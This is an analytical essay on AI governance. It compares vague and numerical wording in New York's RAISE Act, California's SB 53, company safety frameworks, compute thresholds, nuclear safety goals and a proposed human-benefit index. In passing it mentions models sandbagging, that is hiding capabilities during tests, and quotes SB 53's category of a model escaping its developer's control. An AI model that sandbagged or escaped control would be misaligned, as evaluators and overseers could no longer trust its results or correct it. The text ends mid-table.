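New York provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that her proposal replaced the original text with wording nearly identical to California's SB 53. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The San Francisco Public Press compared the two versions.

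| | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, repeat violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Developers covered | Depends on the cost of training | Revenue above $500 million |

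Lobbyists had worked hard for a weaker law. Leading the Future, a political group, campaigned against the act and one of its sponsors. The group had more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Andrew Gounardes, the sponsor in the state Senate, said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists and that the governor's office insisted on California's approach. Late amendments had removed third-party audits from California's bill and cut its fines sharply, after technology companies complained about early versions.

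Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said that Hochul's proposal went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, and that the lobby preferred some of the original wording. Hochul gave vagueness as a reason to weaken the bill, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

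Hochul's objection exposes a weakness in the argument that companies prefer vague wording. The deleted ban was itself vague, since it depended on what counts as an "unreasonable" risk. The amended act contains plenty of numbers. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Companies resist rules that might burden them, whether or not those rules contain numbers, and an open duty backed by a $30 million fine can worry them more than a precise threshold they never expect to reach.

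### Scores for voluntary promises

If vague wording protects companies, we would expect them to make promises that they can easily claim to have kept and that others can't easily check. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and researching risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. They therefore split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

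The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores it describes are consistent with 17%. A low score may mean that a company has poor security, or just that it keeps its defences secret.

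Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was unclear. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed in only 76% of cases, and unclear wording was a main cause of disagreement. If careful outside readers disagree about whether a company kept a commitment, the company can plausibly claim that it did.

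The companies' own safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will limit catastrophic risks, should be more exact. They usually call for extra safeguards once a model reaches some dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

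One group of criteria asked whether a company had defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. No company reached 25%. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm is unacceptable, so the limit could be one in ten or one in a billion. None of the twelve companies set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

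Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write one of the frameworks they scored. That framework, from the Emirati company G42, came third. They also judged only the documents, not the companies' conduct, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 version, which it has since replaced. Even so, companies now have a legal reason to be vague in these documents. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

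### Companies that rewrote their own thresholds

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of the frameworks, and the changes at xAI are the most suspicious. Its February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

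In 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research. The earlier version gave "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020 to 2024, while the new one refers only to acceleration compared with "historical rates". The company may have concluded that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, but Stelling and colleagues found no public explanation for the change. DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk it adds compared with its competitors.

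Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The company removed that commitment in version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

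People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy change by someone involved in it, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. A critic replying on LessWrong recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both accounts can be true if staff described the policy as firmer than its text.

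The old pledge was at least clear enough for outsiders to notice when Anthropic dropped it. If Anthropic had promised only to "scale responsibly", it could have changed its plans without rewording the pledge. Precise wording can therefore be useful even if nobody can enforce it, because it lets people see when a company weakens a commitment.

Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, similar to the figure Google DeepMind removed. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and had written the day before that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. A company using the wording purely as a shield could have waited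 for clearer evidence.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the problem with voluntary principles is institutional design rather than bad faith, because such principles last only until they become inconvenient. He cites OpenAI, whose chief executive called advertising a last resort in 2024. The company announced personalised ads in January 2026.

### Three explanations compared

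Missing numbers may have a more innocent explanation than self-protection. The wording may stay open only until people learn to measure the thing in question, or the drafters may not know what limit to set. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where numbers should appear | Where wording should stay vague |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Where they cost the bound party little | Where a limit would be expensive, even if good measures exist |
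| Stage | Where measurement has matured, and more often in later versions | Where measurement is still new |
| Honest uncertainty | Where people know what level is acceptable | Everywhere else, even if nobody lobbies |

The events at xAI best fit the view that vague wording protects companies, since the thresholds disappeared soon after a model exceeded them. The high thresholds in New York's amended act fit it too. Honest uncertainty also can't easily explain why companies ignore practices that already exist elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. For risk governance, which includes risk officers and audits, that score was 75%, while the median was 20%. Banks have had such arrangements for decades, so AI companies would not have to invent them.

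For risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, copying the best practice of every peer would still yield only 39%. Honest uncertainty is a more convincing explanation for vague wording here, because no company has a good method for others to copy. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, distrust industry-led standards but also expect standards written today to be insufficient within a year. A published framework would look the same whether nobody knows how to set a limit or companies don't want one.

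The stage explanation, that thresholds replace vague wording as measurement improves, fits the evidence worst. The ban on social scoring did arrive later, as the explanation predicts, but it had been held up by a lack of political agreement rather than by problems of measurement. Google DeepMind and xAI removed specific thresholds from later versions of their frameworks, although the explanation predicts they would add them. Economists have had the Gini coefficient since 1912, yet the major benefit clauses set no limit on inequality.

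Declarations are among the vaguest AI governance texts, even though they carry no penalties. This is hard to explain if vague wording is there to protect companies and governments, because they could accept ambitious targets in a declaration at little risk. The drafters may have feared that a legislature would later copy a target into law, as several did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. But it is at least as likely that they couldn't agree on a target.

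Companies also do not always avoid expensive limits. Uruguay imposed minimum pay on delivery platforms, which raises their costs. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, as Abiri recounts. He points out that these limits were in a contract rather than in the company's published principles, and that the other party to the contract had an interest in exactly what they allowed.

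Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause suggests that companies may reject limits that bind them alone but accept the same limits if they bind everyone. We can check this against their positions on legislation. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leading the Future's backers fought a New York law that would have bound their competitors too, so the fear of losing to a rival that may explain Anthropic's conduct doesn't explain theirs.

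The evidence is weakest for benefit clauses. Industry representatives and lobbyists fought over banned uses, dangerous models, fines and incident reports, but in none of these disputes did anyone remove a numerical threshold for human benefit, perhaps because nobody had proposed one. People may not have proposed one because they expected companies to block it, or because they didn't know what it should be.

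Drafts that mark each change and give the reason for it would make it easier to tell whether vague wording reflects self-protection or uncertainty. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a marked comparison alongside each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its policy page. By contrast, the committee writing Europe's technical standards forbids participants to reveal even who else attended a meeting.

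## The case for putting numbers on hazards instead of benefits

Drafters who can't or won't define benefit might still put numbers on danger. People disagree about whether a better life means more income, more free time or a stronger community, but almost nobody welcomes a pandemic or a month without electricity. The philosopher Karl Popper made a general version of this argument in 1945, urging governments to fight concrete evils instead of pursuing an abstract good. Applied to AI, the argument implies that the law should limit how dangerous a system may be and let people decide what is good for them.

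Open wording also works poorly for catastrophes. It leaves a court to decide what was reasonable after the harm is done, which is little use if the first case kills thousands of people. Many of the victims would never have used the system, so they couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a different product.

Governments and companies have tried to measure danger by the computation used to train a model, by the harmful things the model can do, and by the probability that it will cause a particular harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared the three and found that the measures more closely tied to risk are harder to evaluate. Computation is easy to measure but only a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Probability of harm is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capabilities are a better proxy for risk than computation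 and are easier to evaluate than probability of harm.

### Counting the arithmetic

Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a language model from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about:

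6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but just over a third of the 10^26 that other jurisdictions use. The developer can do the calculation before training starts, and so knows in advance which duties will apply. The estimate depends on the model's design, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion per token, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations and fall below every threshold in the table.

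| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 | In force | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California | More than 10^26 | In force | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York | More than 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
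| South Korea | 10^26 or more | In force, with fines postponed | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; report the results to the science ministry |

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

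California adds a second coverage threshold, annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers above that threshold must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York will require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

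In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the threshold will probably matter more than a presumption suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited resources and needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine.

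All four jurisdictions use computation as a coverage threshold. Some proposed treaties would make it an acceptance threshold by banning training runs above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify that limit. These four proposals all aim to prevent catastrophe, but their bans start at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. The two with the lowest limits would ban the 400-billion-parameter model described above, while the other two would allow it with a licence or monitoring.

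Koessler and colleagues advise against using computation to determine whether a project may go ahead, because they think it is too far removed from risk. They recommend it only as a first filter for finding models that need closer inspection.

### Why computation tracks danger poorly

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models as the industry grows. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which amounts to a tenfold increase in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 operations at about 30 in April 2025, with a median forecast of 165 for the end of 2028. Many of those models will be well behind the most advanced ones, but the EU will still presume they are as capable.

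The same threshold can miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less training. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to reach would take 9 × 10^24 two years later, just under the EU's threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for such improvements. But regulators would then have to estimate how much each new method had helped, and the measure would lose much of the simplicity that made computation attractive.

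Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computation when it runs. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations if the model had to answer in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. The EU's threshold, California's, and the one in President Biden's revoked executive order don't count computation at the time of use. California's does count fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the training into stages.

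Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold, but a chatbot trained with 50 times as much computation might be far worse at protein tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model because of its advanced capabilities.

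*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on developers to report their own computation and have no independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that a company has disclosed every training run.

These criticisms lead to conflicting remedies. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April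 the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare many ordinary models only temporarily. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, more than the number above 10^25 in 2025. A higher threshold would also make it easier to miss the small but dangerous models that critics worry about. A rebuttal mechanism would help with harmless large models and the power to designate would help with dangerous small ones, but both require officials to examine the model itself, which a simple numerical threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

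By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify this. Developers can estimate training computation in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify it.

Ansari would keep the training threshold as a filter and add controls on how people use models. He assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. These measures work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a determined government running its own model. Most involve watching what users do, which raises privacy concerns that don't arise when a regulator counts training operations.

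### Describing dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. The developer can release a model below the threshold with ordinary precautions, but needs stronger ones for a model above it and should stop if it can't provide them.

Stelling and colleagues say a company should pair a measurable threshold for risk with a measurable threshold for its safeguards. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the company can't proceed with it until the safeguards reach theirs. For example, a company might decide that once a model can solve a certain share of expert hacking problems, its filters must block a certain share of attempts to misuse it.

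Most published thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for biology at the point where a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This definition identifies the type of user and the danger, but doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful". Other developers also sort models into ordered levels. These show which level is more dangerous, but not by how much, or how close a model is to the next level.

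Replacing "meaningful" with a number is harder than it looks. Suppose a company decides that a model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' success rate in a laboratory planning exercise by more than 10 percentage points. It recruits 80 people. Of the 40 who use only the internet, 6 succeed, and of the 40 who also use the model, 12 do. That is a difference of 15 percentage points, so the model seems to have crossed the threshold. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +33 points, so the model might have made no difference or might have helped far more than the company allows.

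A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would cost more and take longer, and a new model might replace the tested one before the trial ended. A planning exercise also differs from a real attack, in which attackers have to obtain materials and avoid the police, and may have months to learn how to get better answers from the model. Some models might also hide what they can do during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

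These difficulties justify some open-ended wording, but companies could still publish the exercise, the comparison group and the result that would make them delay a release. Even a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, requires judgement about whether a company has reached it.

Koessler and colleagues also point out that when companies set these thresholds, they mostly ask whether a capability could cause a disaster and pay less attention to how likely it is to do so. A threshold based only on what is possible may be too strict, for instance if few people want to misuse the capability or society is already well protected against it. It may also be too loose if many people are waiting for the chance to misuse it.

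### Limiting the probability of harm

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of causing a particular harm in a given period. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no higher than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

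Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would:

1. choose a limit for the risk
2. map the steps by which a model could lead to the harm
3. work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back

For example, a developer decides that releasing its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that five groups try to carry out such an attack each year. Without the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and with it, 1 in 2,000. The added risk is:

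5 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per year

This added risk is 20 times the limit, so a model with that capability needs safeguards that prevent at least 95% of it. The company has a reason for its capability threshold and a target for its safeguards, and critics can dispute each step.

They could start with the number of groups. If there were 50 instead of 5, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.5% of the added risk. Companies know what their models can do, but intelligence agencies know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information needed for the calculation. Someone would also have to decide how to add up the limits, because if ten companies each used their full allowance, the combined risk could be close to 1 in 1,000 per year.

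The choice of baseline matters for risks as well as benefits. If the developer assumed a competitor was about to release a similar model anyway, the added risk might be close to zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then justify reckless behaviour by expecting the others to be reckless.

A risk limit set beforehand can't be fitted to the results, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. When there is little data to check the estimate against, small changes to each assumption could bring it under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or separate experts who each estimate only one step of the process. They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

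People who agree that mass death is bad can also disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators use for accidents killing 1,000 people. British regulators considered a yearly probability of 1 in a million acceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

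Regulators who set a limit on risk still have to judge how useful the activity is, because people accept more risk from something useful. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery may help millions of people without earning its developer much money, and a profitable product may help hardly anyone.

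This weakens the argument for measuring hazards instead of benefits, but doesn't defeat it. Someone setting a limit on the probability of a biological attack needs only a rough idea of AI's benefits, because a very low limit would be right under most views of them. For moderate harms, such as errors in medical advice, the right limit depends much more on how many people the same system helps.

### How nuclear regulators chose a number

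US nuclear regulation shows that a vague safety goal can become a number, though this can take a long time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it. Regulators at first relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a standard reactor until a 1975 study. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 increased the pressure to define how safe was safe enough.

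The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted trial safety goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986. It later added a benchmark for the reactor itself, so the goals ranged from a general aim to a quantity engineers could calculate.

| Step | Wording or value |
|---|---|
| Legal duty (1954) | "adequate protection" |
| Safety goal (1983, confirmed in 1986) | "no significant additional risk to life and health" |
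| Health objective (1986) | For people within a mile of a plant, a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1% of that from all other accidents |
| Reactor benchmark (1990) | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year |

Each step makes the one above it easier to check. If about 5 in 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, the health objective allows a nearby resident a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. Nobody could confirm a risk that small by counting deaths. But engineers can estimate how often the core would be damaged by studying how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and working out which combinations of failures would lead to an accident. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the benchmark would average one core-damage accident per century.

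The NRC abandoned one of the intermediate steps in 1993. It had wanted the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material to stay below 1 in a million per reactor per year. Its staff spent several years trying to define "large release" and found that any definition would make the rule several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve. A drafter who turns "benefit to humanity" into an indicator runs the same risk of imposing a different policy from the one people agreed on.

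The NRC also never made these numbers conditions for a licence. In 1990 it said the calculations were still too uncertain for that, and it later told its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Plants must comply with ordinary regulations, and the goals help officials judge whether those regulations are strict enough. The closest equivalent for AI would therefore be a public risk target that regulators use to test their own rules. A model whose estimated risk exceeded the target would not be banned automatically.

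AI developers lack much of the evidence that engineers use to put numbers on hazards in industrial plants. There have been few serious AI incidents to learn from, and a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, as a plant does with its pumps and valves. Researchers often can't explain why a model fails, and a new model may behave differently from the last. Some of the worst possibilities have never happened, so experts have to estimate them by judgement and modelling.

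The nuclear precedent is also less helpful for deliberate misuse than for accidents. The NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Many AI safety frameworks focus on deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon.

Nuclear regulators set their final safety goals 11 years after the first usable method for estimating risk, while its results were still very uncertain. Officials could still use the estimates to find weak points. AI regulators could also start before they have perfect data, by requiring companies to record near misses and small failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

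### Who has to fill in the numbers

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments said in a ministerial statement that they intended to identify the thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI would be severe without safeguards. At the same summit, sixteen companies committed to setting out when severe risks, if not adequately reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model, or other factors.

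The Seoul commitments call for a threshold, but each company chooses what to measure and where to set the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that the resulting frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so they add little to the original commitment.

The EU made this exercise part of the law. Developers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and must then give the AI Office a safety framework. Under the code, they should define measurable levels for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, justify how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if they conclude that it is. The AI Office can question their reasoning, which makes this stricter than a voluntary promise, but the code sets no maximum probability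 for the office to enforce. The code therefore resembles Article 9 of the AI Act, under which companies choose the thresholds for their own tests.

California's legislature did put numbers on the harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

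- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

An earlier version of the bill set the number at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's original act also used 100 before the legislature adopted California's definition. Legislators can evidently agree on a number of deaths without a theory of why 50 is better than 100.

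The definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 51 people would probably be "material", but it's unclear whether a 1 in 100,000 chance would be. The law requires large developers to explain how they set their own capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risk and respond to it, but it doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses such a risk. If a company significantly changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This would make it harder to remove a threshold quietly, although the law doesn't set a standard for the justification.

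The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a chatbot's medical advice contributed to 2,000 deaths, one patient at a time, those deaths would not meet the definition. Other laws, such as consumer protection or product liability law, may cover them, and legislators had reason to keep a law on catastrophes narrow. But what the definition covers still depends heavily on which hazards legislators choose to count.

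### Safe for everyone and useful to no one

A company could comply with all these limits on computation, capability and risk without benefiting anyone. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model that can't help with weapons or hacking and has almost no chance of killing anybody. The company then has the model mass-produce online advertisements that readers dislike and advertisers soon stop paying for.

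Hazard limits might also miss a product that makes many people worse off. Koessler and colleagues discuss a possible rule that counts only direct harm from developing or using a system, and note that it would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Kandasamy objects that systems can each pass their assessments but together damage the economy.

Defenders of hazard limits can reply that aviation regulators leave passengers to decide whether a flight is worth taking, and that other laws deal with wages and taxes. This is a good reason not to expect a safety law to deliver every kind of benefit, but it doesn't help a judge or director apply a clause that promises benefit to humanity. If a company develops a safe, cheap AI tutor for poor schools and then keeps it off the market, it hasn't exceeded any hazard limit, but the judge or director would still have to decide whether it had broken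 the clause.

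## The case for computing human benefit: the Human Utility Factor

A judge can't tell from hazard limits whether people have benefited, so Kandasamy proposes calculating it. After surveying thirty-two instruments and finding no limit on economy-wide harm, Kandasamy defines the Human Utility Factor (HUF), a single number for how well a country's people fare as automation spreads, and derives three legal limits from it. The proposal is precise enough for anyone to redo the arithmetic. Doing so reproduces much of the results table but not the central threshold, and the harms that motivated the formula barely change its result.

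### Why look at the whole economy

Kandasamy argues that AI law can miss the harm many systems cause together, even when each one passes inspection. Suppose 500 companies each install software that does a fifth of their clerical work. Every system is accurate and fair, has a person overseeing it, and passes its assessment under the EU AI Act. Together, the companies could still put many clerks out of work in the same year, when few other firms are hiring clerks. Those clerks would spend less and pay less tax just as the government needed more money for benefits and retraining.

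Kandasamy gives three reasons why assessing systems one at a time can't detect this harm. It comes from many lawful decisions interacting in one labour market. It may arrive suddenly, after national statistics have hardly changed for a long time. It is also hard to reverse, because people lose skills once they leave a job, and displaced workers may still earn less a decade later.

The first reason holds whether or not one accepts HUF, because a product assessment examines a product. The second depends on economic models that contain a tipping point. HUF's inequality term rises linearly, so the formula has no tipping point and could not show the sudden shift that Kandasamy wants regulators to anticipate.

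Kandasamy favors some automation. Without it, output per worker stagnates and people stay in what the paper calls the "overwork trap", with jobs but little time for anything else. The index should therefore peak somewhere between no automation and complete automation.

### From a working week to an index

The calculation starts with five weekdays, or 120 hours. Kandasamy treats the weekend as protected rest and subtracts 13 hours a day for sleep, travel and personal care, which leaves 55 hours a week. A full-time American worker spends roughly 40 of those hours on work, 7 on family and 8 on rest. Automation takes over some of the work hours, and the index depends on what happens to the hours it frees.

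| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| h | Working hours per week that automation takes over | 0 to 40 |
| α and β | Shares of those hours that go to family and to rest; their sum is the redistribution share | 0.05 each |
| ρ | Employment coverage, the share of the workforce with access to work | 0.95 |
| w* | Living-wage floor, relative to the wage before automation | 0.85 |
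| δ | How strongly automation shifts income from workers to owners | 0.6 |
| φ | Rise in output per head if automation takes over all 40 hours | 0.066 |
| κ | How strongly inequality responds to that shift in income | 0.02 |
| G₀ | Gini coefficient before automation | 0.41 |

HUF is the product of three components:

HUF = Agency × Wellbeing × Economic Stability

Multiplying them means that a zero in one component makes the whole index zero, however good the others are.

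Agency measures whether people have time, access to work and adequate pay:

Agency = [1 − (1 − α − β) × h/55] × ρ × I

The bracket shrinks when freed hours go to neither family nor rest. I is the wage divided by the living-wage floor, with a maximum of 1, and the wage is:

wage = (1 − δ × h/40) × (1 + φ × h/40)

Wellbeing compares time for family and rest with the starting 7 and 8 hours:

Wellbeing = √[(7 + αh)/7 × (8 + βh)/8]

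Economic Stability combines equality, output and employment coverage:

Economic Stability = (1 − G)/(1 − G₀) × (1 + φ × h/40) × ρ

G = G₀ + κ × δ × (h/40) × (1 − α − β)

Suppose automation takes over 20 hours a week in the United States. Only 2 of those hours go to family and rest, so 18 of the 55 are lost and the bracketed term in Agency is 0.673. The wage falls to 0.723 of its old level. Dividing that by the floor of 0.85 gives 0.851, so Agency is 0.673 × 0.95 × 0.851 = 0.544. Family time rises from 7 to 8 hours and rest from 8 to 9, which makes Wellbeing 1.134. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.4154, which makes Economic Stability 0.972. The product of the three is 0.60, and Kandasamy gives 0.597.

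### Three countries and three limits

The Canadian and Nordic settings differ from the American one only in their starting inequality and redistribution share. The Nordic setting is a blend of Sweden and the Netherlands. These are Kandasamy's published results:

| Setting | Starting Gini | Redistribution share | HUF at 0 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | Peak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
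| United States | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.597 | 0.206 | 0.895 at 0 hours | "Moratorium warranted" |
| Canada | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.908 | 1.373 | 1.084 | 1.373 at about 20 hours | Moderate automation beneficial |
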